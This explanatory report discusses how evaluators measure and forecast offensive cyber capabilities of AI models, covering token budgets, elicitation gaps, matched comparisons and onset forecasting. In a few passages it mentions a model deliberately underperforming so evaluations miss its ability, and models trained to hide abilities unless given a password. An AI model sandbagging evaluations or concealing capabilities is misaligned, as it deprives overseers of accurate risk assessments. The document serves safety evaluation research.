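Evaluators can use the same number of tokens for one long trial or several short ones. A long trial lets the model explore, correct mistakes and build on what it has found. Short trials let it start over several times, but each must be long enough for the model to finish the task.

AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Twenty-five short trials would use as many tokens as one long trial, but which works better depends on how the 5% is spread across tasks. If each short trial had an independent 5% chance of success on every task, at least one of the 25 would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for the long trial. But if the model always solved one task in twenty within 2 million tokens and never solved the others that quickly, the 25 short trials would solve only 5% of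 tasks, while the long trial would still solve 30%.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long trial with ten short trials on their five main benchmarks, using the same total budget for both. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten short trials succeeded. At the largest budgets, splitting the budget raised the average score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only 6 points on TerminalBench and 3 on each of FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On those last three benchmarks, the short trials did better only when the total budget was close to the maximum. Newer models generally gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse with short trials on FrontierMath.

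Network attacks resemble the software tasks more than the exam questions, because the model changes its environment as it works and has to build on those changes. Dividing 100 million tokens among ten trials of The Last Ones would leave 10 million for each, well below the smallest budget with which any model has finished. If an attacker can pay for ten trials of 100 million tokens each, the campaign's chance of success depends on the success rate at 100 million tokens. Evaluators who put a rate measured at 10 million tokens into the campaign formula would underestimate the risk, however many attempts they assumed.

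### How to read a curve of success against budget

Evaluators can measure how the token budget affects the success rate without running a separate test at each budget. They run every trial up to the largest budget and record how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. The share of trials that had succeeded by a given number of tokens only approximates the success rate at that budget, because a model that knows it has fewer tokens may work differently.

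These curves usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so that every doubling of the budget takes up the same width. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues measured the slope at the end of the curve by comparing the score y at the largest budget with the score at half that budget:

slope = (y(largest) − y(half)) / log₁₀(2)

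The slope is the gain in success rate, in percentage points, per tenfold increase in tokens. If 20% of trials have succeeded by 25 million tokens and 23% by 50 million, the slope is about 10 points. If the slope stayed the same, the success rate would reach 33% at 500 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as nearly flat if its slope was below one point.

If the curve is still rising at the token limit, the final score is a lower bound on what the model can do in that setup, but raising the limit may not increase the score much. METR noticed that the curve for Opus 4.5 with Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so it repeated the measurement with 32 million and found that the model's time horizon barely changed.

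A flat curve is also ambiguous. The model may have reached its limit, or a time limit, a cap on the number of turns or poor context management may have prevented it from using the extra tokens. Before an onset, the curve for a model that never succeeds is flat at zero, whether the model has no chance at the task or would have succeeded with twice the budget.

Even if no run on The Last Ones finishes, the number of steps completed may rise with the token budget, so evaluators can plot this partial progress. They can also check why the failed runs ended. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports a joint test in which one model ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at a set of cyber challenges, and another in only 19%. The second model usually gave up long before the limit. A larger budget could help the first model, unless it was using its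 tokens on unproductive work. The second would need a different prompt or scaffold before a larger budget could help much.

Evaluators can also use a task's length to check whether a token budget is plausible before any model has solved the task. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber challenges, AISI compared the time a skilled human would need with the fewest tokens any model had used to succeed. A task ten times as long took roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Tasks that would take a person an hour took millions of tokens, and week-long tasks took billions. Individual tasks varied a lot around this trend.

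### How unequal tests distort an onset

The table gives success rates for two imaginary models on one task.

| | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0% | 15% |
| Newer model | 5% | 50% |

If evaluators tested the older model with the smaller budget and the newer one with the larger, the success rate would appear to jump from 0% to 50%, even though the older model could already succeed 15% of the time with the larger budget. If the newer model were no better than the older one, this comparison would still show a rise from 0% to 15%, and evaluators would mistake the effect of the larger budget for the onset of the capability.

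If the older model were instead tested with 100 million tokens and the newer one with 10 million, the success rate would appear to fall from 15% to 5%, hiding a large improvement. Testing both with 10 million tokens would be fair but could easily miss the improvement, since the newer model would fail ten trials in a row about 60% of the time. Only testing both with 100 million tokens would show the increase from 15% to 50%.

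Such a mismatch can easily arise with AISI's results on The Last Ones, because AISI ran the oldest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, only up to 10 million tokens and later models up to 100 million. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by comparing models at 10 million tokens. At that budget, the average number of completed steps rose almost sixfold, from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. Comparing GPT-4o's 1.7 steps with the 16 that Opus 4.6 averaged at 100 million tokens would show a ninefold increase, part of which came from the larger budget.

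Differences in engineering effort can have the same effect. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less time on the others. If evaluators spend more time tuning scaffolds for a promising new model than they did for its predecessor, some of its apparent progress will come from the extra tuning.

### A matched-budget comparison

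McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations under the same protocol and over the same wide range of budgets. For two models near an onset, evaluators could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the tasks in advance, including some that neither model has solved.
2. Give both models the same tools, feedback, rules for submission and number of trials.
3. Run both up to the same large budget, which should exceed the likely minimum for the longest task.
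4. Plot both curves and compare the models at several budgets.
5. Repeat the test with the best scaffold for each model, after spending similar effort on tuning both.

The shared setup in the first four steps shows how much the model itself has changed. The fifth step is closer to the threat, because an attacker will use whichever setup works best. If evaluators find a better scaffold while testing the newer model, they should try it on the older one too. Otherwise they can't tell whether the scaffold or the model produced the improvement.

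AISI compared open and closed models by giving each one the same 70 cyber tasks, with five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, AISI kept the token limit in its trend measurements so that results would stay comparable, while acknowledging that it lowered the models' success rates. Without the limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate time horizons. A low fixed limit is reasonable for following a long trend, but evaluators also need runs with a high limit to find out what a new model can do.

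Giving every model the same number of tokens does not make the test equally favourable to all of them. *R³-Bench* (2026) tested how well models divide a shared token budget among several problems, relative to the best division for each model. Pairs of models with nearly the same general ability differed by 10 to 21 percentage points on this measure, about as much as pairs further apart in ability. One model may therefore waste tokens that another would use well. This is a real difference in performance, but a scaffold that divides the budget for the model might remove it.

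Token prices also differ between models, so an attacker may care more about how models compare at equal spending. Irregular compared costs when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same version of its benchmark, and Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper. But Irregular assumed the same price per token for both models, so the difference reflects only Astra's use of fewer tokens, whereas an attacker would pay the actual prices.

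### Estimating the elicitation gap

Evaluators can measure how much a better setup raises a model's score, which shows the least that weak elicitation was lowering it. They can't measure the full effect directly, because they would need to know the best possible setup. Starace cites a study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with weak elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. Weak elicitation therefore lowered the score by at least 29 percentage points, and a third method might have shown a larger effect.

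Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a task, can test whether a model has abilities that prompting fails to draw out. But it is hard to know when elicitation has found everything a model can do. *The Elicitation Game* (2025) avoided this problem by training models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers therefore knew what each model could do before they tried to recover the ability without the password. Fine-tuning worked best among the methods they tested. Because the abilities were hidden artificially, the result helps to rank methods but doesn't show how much they would miss in an ordinary model.

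Fine-tuning can also fail for mundane reasons. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that a model may do better with strategies no human would use than by imitating human demonstrations, and that training may need more examples than evaluators have. Both problems are likely before an onset, when no model has produced a successful attack to learn from. If a model does succeed after fine-tuning, the training may have taught it something new rather than revealed an ability it already had. This distinction hardly matters when assessing the risk from people who can fine-tune the model themselves.

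Refusals are easier to measure separately. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) compares open models before and after researchers remove their safeguards. It estimates dangerous capability by multiplying how often a model answers dangerous questions by its accuracy on related harmless ones. The gap between the two versions grew with model size in both Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, but two model families are too few to establish a general pattern. The estimate could also be too high if the models are less accurate on the dangerous questions than on the harmless ones.

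A second team can find what the first one missed. AISI and Irregular each tested larger budgets on their own private cyber tasks, and both found gains, so a quirk of one task set or scaffold is unlikely to explain the result. Ideally, a second team would also try to raise the score on the first team's tasks. If a serious effort fails, the remaining gap between the score and the model's ability is probably smaller, although both teams may have overlooked the same method. If the model deliberately underperforms, there could be a gap that none of these checks reveals.

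Researchers disagree about whether the elicitation gap is shrinking. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that it has shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on many kinds of tasks. The commenter suggests using a model's performance on the tasks it was trained on as a rough upper limit on how well it could do messy real-world work. But the argument applies mainly to budgets like those used in training. AISI's evidence concerns much larger budgets, where newer models gain more than older ones. Training may have closed much of the gap at ordinary budgets while the gain from very large budgets has grown.

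### From METR's 2024 guidelines to current practice

METR's March 2024 elicitation guidelines divide failures into three kinds. Spurious failures, such as refusals or software bugs, have an easy general fix. Real failures have no obvious fix. Tradeoffs have an easy fix on one task that might cause problems on another. For example, evaluators might make a model check its work less to save tokens.

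METR asked evaluators to improve the agent on a development set of tasks and then measure it on a separate test set. If a spurious failure appeared in the test, they could fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They would leave a real failure in the score if they had already tried to fix that kind of failure during development. METR also asked evaluators to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the results dramatically, and suggested that another team should try to improve them.

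METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation. The distinction between fixable and real failures is still useful, but no single set of rules has replaced the guidelines. In July 2025, AISI described a more experimental approach in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Its researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study, test prompts and tools, and record which techniques work and which fail. AISI cites research in which better elicitation improved performance by about the same amount as using 5 to 20 times more training compute.

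Evaluators now also vary the budget rather than fixing it. AISI tests frontier models at several budgets, and METR used a success curve to check its own budget limit. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning, and non-public information about what the models could do. Outside evaluators with this access can see why a model failed and compare their results with the developer's, which was rarely possible with public versions.

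Published results often omit the details that readers need to judge elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources for the benchmarks they studied and found that 42 did not give a token budget and 28 did not give the number of submissions allowed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes how publication delays, limited access to models and incomplete reporting can also make the claims in academic papers differ from what current models can do. A score of zero reported without a budget or a description of the scaffold is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

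### How much effort is enough

The answer depends on the attacker. Buying more tokens takes money but almost no skill, and Folkerts and colleagues found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Building a good scaffold takes some skill, though an attacker may be able to download one. Fine-tuning usually requires a model with downloadable weights, stolen weights, or a company that offers training as a service.

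Small criminals can already afford large token budgets. According to The Decoder, a 100-million-token attempt at an AISI cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with Opus or 840 with DeepSeek. AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on its shorter cyber tasks. An evaluation that stops at 10 million tokens to save money therefore uses fewer tokens than many real attackers could afford.

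A larger budget per attempt can be less efficient for an attacker. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high at very small budgets because few attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is roughly what an attacker who wants cheap successes would spend on each attempt. A wealthy attacker with one valuable target might spend far more, so evaluators should not assume that larger budgets pose no danger. The cost per success is undefined until an attempt succeeds, so it can't guide the choice of budget before then.

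One safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls for extrapolating from the company's own elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers it is worried about. The assessment gave the framework 75% on this criterion and asked for more detail about those resources. Without that detail, outsiders can't check whether the company tested for a hobbyist with $100 or a state with its own engineers.

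AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it defines by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve new tasks. This is a sensible stopping rule for the budget, but it doesn't test whether a better scaffold or further training would raise the score. A stronger case for stopping would also require a budget at least as large as the likely attacker's and a second team that had tried and failed to improve the result. Evaluators should also allow for falling prices, since people may use a model for years after its release. If they can't meet these conditions, they should report the score as a lower bound and leave a wider safety margin below the capability threshold.

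## Can the onset be forecast from models that still fail?

Better elicitation shows more of what the current model can do, but developers also want to know when a later model will succeed. If every model so far has scored zero, there is no trend to extrapolate, so forecasters look for a related measure that is already changing from one model to the next and extrapolate that instead.

### Counting very rare successes

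One candidate for forecasting the onset is the success rate itself, provided that evaluators can measure it where ordinary tests record zero. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such low rates in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* using a procedure called PassUntil, which has a model answer the same question until r answers are correct. If that takes K answers, the estimated success rate is r/K. They set r at 1 or 2 and gave up after about 100,000 answers.

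They then derived how the rate should grow with the size of the model. A model's loss on each token falls roughly as a power of N, its number of parameters, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the token probabilities. With some simplifying assumptions, this gives:

p = exp(−c × N^(−α))

The constants c and α come from fitting the curve to smaller models. On this curve, every tenfold increase in size multiplies −log p by the same factor, so log(−log p) is a straight line against log N. If one model succeeds once in 100,000 trials and a model ten times as large succeeds once in 1,000, −log p falls from 11.5 to 6.9, a factor of 0.6. Three more tenfold increases would then give success rates of 1.6%, 8.3% and 22%. An evaluator who ran ten trials per model would probably see no successes until the fourth model, although the success rates of the first two are enough to fit the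 curve.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of small models, fitted the curve to those with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and predicted the results of a model with 2.4 billion. They fitted either one curve to a whole set of questions or a separate curve to each question. The table gives the errors relative to the actual rate.

| Task | Actual success rate | Error with one curve | Error with separate curves |
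|---|---|---|---|
| Coding exercises, first series | 5.99% | +9% | −0.05% |
| Coding exercises, second series | 4.28% | +21% | +3% |
| Reasoning about dates, second series | 0.35% | +9% | +2% |
| Guessing films from emojis, second series | 0.26% | −9% | +19% |

The 0.05% error highlighted in the abstract is the smallest of the eight. All eight errors are small enough to be useful, but the forecast extended only to a model 1.6 times the size of the largest fitted model, with about 2.6 times its training compute.

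Cost is the main obstacle to using this on dangerous tasks. Estimating a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a typical relative error of 30% takes about 111,000 trials. That is feasible for short coding exercises, but on a range like Zero Energy, at $168 and 15.4 hours per trial, it would cost about $19 million and take 195 years on one copy of the range. Stopping at the first success saves trials but biases the estimate upward. If K is the number of trials run and the true rate is 1 in 10,000, 1/K averages about nine times the true rate, because an early success produces a very large value. Stopping at the second success and using 1/(K − 1) removes this bias, though the estimate remains very noisy.

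A forecast can also fail because success doesn't grow as the formula assumes. Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which the model had to follow unusual patterns in its prompt. On five of them, success grew faster than the formula allows, so a forecast from the smaller models would have put the onset too late. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues also proved that if each step in a chain follows the formula at its own speed, growth on the whole chain slows down as the hardest steps come to dominate. A straight line through the early models would then put the onset too early.

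Later work has tried to predict success over many attempts from a small number of samples. One approach in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a distribution to the success rates on different problems, then averages the campaign formula over it. This helps estimate the risk from a campaign with the current model, but it doesn't predict how the next model will perform. The approach also sets the highest possible success rate by slightly scaling up the highest observed rate. If the model never succeeded on any problem, that maximum is zero, so the forecast is zero however many attempts the attacker makes.

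### Bringing the jump forward with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a weaker model succeed at a task that would otherwise be beyond it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to predict when later models would succeed without it. They described a model's performance with a line that stays flat at chance level and turns upward at a certain pre-training loss, E:

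performance = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

Fine-tuning moved the turning point towards weaker models, and more training examples moved it further. With D examples, the turning point followed:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned many saved versions of one model on different amounts of data and fitted this curve. They then predicted the turning point for models without fine-tuning by reducing D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

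To check the method, the researchers fitted it to versions of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared the forecasts with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats (a unit of loss) of the true turning point. They then withheld the stronger versions of the small model to see how early the forecast would have worked. Measured in training compute, the lead was 4.3 times for a set of exam questions and 3.9 times for school mathematics, but only 2.3 times for judging grammar and 1.9 times for common-sense questions. On school mathematics, one forecast missed between two that succeeded.

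*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute of large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, these leads amount to 8 to 19 months, or less if better training methods also lower the loss. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, but on abilities that smaller models already showed.

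Snell and colleagues also made one forecast closer to the frontier of the time. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16% of APPS, a difficult set of programming problems. The researchers predicted that the same family would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. They couldn't check this, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

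For a dangerous task, evaluators would need access to several versions of the model, permission to train them, and often several hundred solved examples that human experts would have to write. Snell and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents that must combine many skills, as most network attacks require.

Later research tells us more about the method's assumptions than about its accuracy. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) supports the assumption that models with the same perplexity (a measure derived from the loss) have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities. But the models that Snell and colleagues studied differed mainly in size and amount of training data. Current agents also differ in how developers train them after pre-training, which the pre-training loss doesn't reflect.

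Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, used internal mechanisms that form before an ability appears to predict when it would appear in individual training runs of small models. Howe also counted false alarms on 33 runs in which the ability could not develop. In one artificial language, the mechanism was useful for other reasons, and it gave a false alarm in all ten such runs. Combining several signs removed the false alarms. The method only works for abilities whose precursors researchers already know, which probably rules out long network attacks for now.

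### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A model may almost always fail or refuse, yet respond quite differently to a few unusual prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated how bad the worst prompt would be in a much larger set than they had tested. For each prompt, they measured the probability p that the model would produce a harmful output, then converted it to a score:

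ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above ψ is roughly a straight line, aψ + b. Setting that share to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting this score back to a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of n prompts. Jones and colleagues estimated a and b from the ten highest scores in their test, and a is negative.

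Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by a constant factor, as each tenfold increase in model size does in PassUntil. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful output, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The riskiest prompt's forecast chance of producing that output is then 0.2% among 10,000 prompts, 1.7% among 100,000 and 6.5% among a million.

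In the main experiment, Claude models received prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the riskiest prompt would be in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the prompts. Of Jones and colleagues' forecasts, 72% were within one order of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude.

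The extreme-value method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal method 72%. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

These forecasts are about heavier use of one model, so they don't show when a later model will gain an ability. They may still show that the onset has already happened, for example if the model regularly succeeds with a rare prompt that evaluators never tried.

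Jones and colleagues assumed that the larger set would contain the same kinds of prompts as the test, and they didn't study attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's answers. They also needed at least ten prompts with a non-zero probability of producing the harmful output. They could often calculate these probabilities directly from the model, because the output was a single known sentence. An intrusion lasting many hours has no single correct transcript, so evaluators would have to estimate the probabilities by running many complete trials with each prompt.

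*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient way to estimate the risk of each prompt, and uses the estimates to predict the worst prompt in an unseen set. The test used 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each, with 30% used for fitting and 70% for checking. The unseen set was therefore only 2.3 times as large as the fitted one, which is much easier to extrapolate to than a set a hundred times as large.

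### Trends in task length

Forecasters can also measure success on shorter tasks and ask how soon models will manage longer ones. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR usually sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful human times, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a logistic curve:

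log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here t is the human time, α and β describe the model, and the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). METR plots the horizons of successive models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates. The slope of a straight line through them gives the doubling time. To forecast when models will reach a longer task, one divides its length by the current horizon, takes the base-2 logarithm to get the number of doublings, and multiplies by the doubling time.

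Researchers have since applied this method to cybersecurity. Peters (2025), a self-described rough research note, used five cyber benchmarks and found a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten security professionals and found a horizon of about three hours in 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The table compares their doubling times with those from AISI and METR (2026).

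| Source | Tasks | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Mostly software | 2019 to 2025 | 6.4 months |
| METR | Mostly software | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| METR | Mostly software | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| Peters | Cyber | Five years to mid-2025 | About 5 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, estimate of November 2025 | Cyber | Not stated | 8 months |
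| AISI, estimate of February 2026 | Cyber | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |

METR and Lyptus Research both found faster progress in recent years, but the choice of tasks also affects the result. When METR revised its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models were mostly the same. Peters and Lyptus Research both followed METR's method over partly the same years, but their long-run doubling times differ by a factor of two. A forecast therefore depends on which rate it uses. Going from a 3-hour horizon to a 48-hour one takes four doublings, which is 12 months at METR's fastest rate and 39 months at Lyptus Research's slowest.

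### What happened to the cyber trend in 2026

AISI's trend uses 80% horizons at 2.5 million tokens per task. In its data up to February 2026, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, so the trend looked robust. The next two models AISI reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were both far above the trend. AISI called their results some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, and could not say whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

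A rough calculation shows how large the error could be. AISI estimated the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. An eight-hour horizon is 30 times as long, or 4.9 doublings. At 4.7 months per doubling, models would reach that horizon in August 2027, and at eight months per doubling, around the end of 2028. In the spring of 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI never published such a forecast. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend line, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a year.

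These results are also at the limit of what the method can measure. If a model solves almost everything, including the longest tasks, the data can't be used to tell at what length it starts to fail, so the fitted horizon could be almost any large number. METR has the same problem and describes its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or 16 months of progress at METR's rate since 2023.

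### Beyond the longest tested task

More long tasks would narrow these intervals, but extrapolating past the longest task also requires human time to remain a good guide to difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this relationship on METR's data by replacing the straight line in log time with a flexible curve. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily. A model whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both horizons grew tenfold. The curve also predicted held-out results better than the straight line did.

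Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow the same line. If difficulty hardly rises between 30 and 300 hours, a model that manages the shorter tasks will soon manage the longer ones, and an onset could come years ahead of the trend. If difficulty rises steeply, progress could appear to stall. Data from tasks under 30 hours can't distinguish the two cases. Human completion times are also less certain for the longest tasks, because METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

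Even inside the tested range, the fitted curve can be far from the data. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none lasting two to four hours. The curve smoothed over this drop and gave a horizon of 59 minutes. A prediction from the curve for a three-hour task would have overestimated the model's success.

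A horizon also applies only to the kind of task it was measured on. METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because of poor perception. An attack that requires both writing code and operating a graphical control panel could therefore be much harder for a model than the total time it takes a human would suggest.

### Predicting from general capability scores

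Pimpale and colleagues made no assumption about task length. They related each benchmark to a general measure of how good a model is, the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. They first fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models over time, then an S-shaped curve, σ, from ratings to benchmark scores:

rating = c × release date + d

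score = σ(e × rating + f)

To test this, they fitted the curves to the older of 38 models and predicted the frontier scores of the newer ones on six benchmarks. The typical error was 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve fitted directly to release dates. Another general measure, which combines many benchmark results into one number, had a slightly lower error of 8.2 points, but Elo ratings were available for more frontier models. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate a forecast a year ahead would be.

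A February 2025 paper gave a lower and a higher forecast for each of three agent benchmarks. The lower forecast assumed a simple scaffold, and the higher one used the best publicly reported results.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best public results | Strong performance expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
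| Cybench (cyber challenges) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.73 | No forecast | Expert score of 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates in the last column assume the best public results where a forecast for them exists, and the ranges are 95% intervals.

The software forecast held up fairly well. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-Bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, six points below the higher forecast and 27 above the lower one. Cybench probably moved faster than predicted. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost every challenge at least once in 30 attempts. That standard is more generous than an average success rate, so the size of the error is unclear. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they fitted them mostly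 to models built before developers began training for lengthy reasoning.

If every model has failed a task, the method has no scores above zero to fix the position of the S-shaped curve. A curve that rises just above the current best rating then fits as well as one that rises at a much higher rating. Benchmarks like Cybench avoid this problem by including easy challenges, but the method then forecasts the average score across the whole set.

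### Why a smooth average can hide a surprise

In a hypothetical set of 100 tasks, models always fail each task until a certain month and always solve it afterwards. If those months are spread evenly over five years, the average score rises by about 1.7 percentage points a month in a nearly straight line. A forecaster could predict next year's average accurately without knowing whether models will first solve a particular task next month or in four years.

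Real tasks aren't quite so abrupt, but many come close. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved around a third of the tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours and never solved another third. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. They would have expected about 60% if the time a task takes humans had alone determined each run's chance of success. A 50% success rate therefore largely reflects a mixture of tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't.

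The same pattern appears when researchers try to predict benchmark results from training. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) examined 46 tasks and found that performance followed a regular curve on only 39% of them. On the other 28 tasks, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse as models grew, or stayed flat and then jumped. Pimpale and colleagues cite a similar result from earlier work by Owen, in which researchers could predict average performance on a large collection of tasks but not performance on the individual tasks.

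Chance may partly determine when a capability appears. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten copies of a small model that differed only in their random starting values. The copies learned to repeat a sequence at different points in training, and some of the smallest never did. All ten copies succeeded at the two larger sizes reported, and larger models learned earlier on average. If something similar happens in frontier models, knowing exactly how a developer trains its next model would still leave some uncertainty about which tasks that model will solve.

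### Lead time, cost and stability

The methods differ in how far ahead they have worked and in what must stay the same for the forecast to hold.

| Method | Lead shown so far | Main cost | What must stay stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rare successes | 1.6 times the parameters | About 111,000 trials for a rate of 1 in 10,000 | The growth curve for that task |
| Fine-tuning | 1.9 to 4.3 times the training compute | Many training runs and often hundreds of solved examples | The link between loss and ability |
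| Riskiest prompts | Up to 1,000 times as many prompts, with the same model | Measuring tiny probabilities for each prompt | The mix of prompts |
| Task-length trend | Years in principle, but two models broke AISI's trend within months | Long tasks with human timings | The doubling time, and the link between length and difficulty |
| General capability scores | About 11 months | Little beyond ordinary testing | The pace of progress, and the link between ratings and scores |

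Trends in task length and in general scores require the fewest resources to use if a developer already has test results. They can forecast furthest ahead, but they depend most on progress continuing as before, and they are useful for deciding when to build harder tests. Measuring rare successes and fine-tuning models give more direct evidence about a particular task, but they forecast less far ahead and require far more resources.

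None of these methods would have reliably dated the onset on Zero Energy while GPT-5.6 Sol was still failing. Applying the growth curve from PassUntil to separate milestones takes fewer trials, because success rates are higher on each milestone than on the whole task. Suppose that a task has four milestones, and that the success rate p on each rose from 1% in one model to 10% in the next, so that −log p halved. If −log p halves again, a third model will pass each milestone 32% of the time and complete the whole task in 1% of trials, up from one in 10,000. With one more halving, a fourth would complete it 10% of the time.

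Evaluators could measure the 10% rates with about 100 runs per milestone and the 1% rates with about 1,100, far fewer than the 111,000 complete trials that a direct estimate would need. They would still have to assume that prepared states resemble real ones and that two points are enough to determine the curve. If every model has failed one of the milestones, evaluators have no curve to extend for it, and the onset date may depend on that milestone alone.

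## When do the first successes show a real change?

When a model completes a task that every earlier model failed, evaluators usually have only a few successes to judge from. An older model might have succeeded with the same luck, or the test might be faulty. The cyber-range results of 2026 include weak evidence of a real change (3 successes in 10 trials) and much stronger evidence (11 in 11).

### From 3 of 10 to 12 of 12

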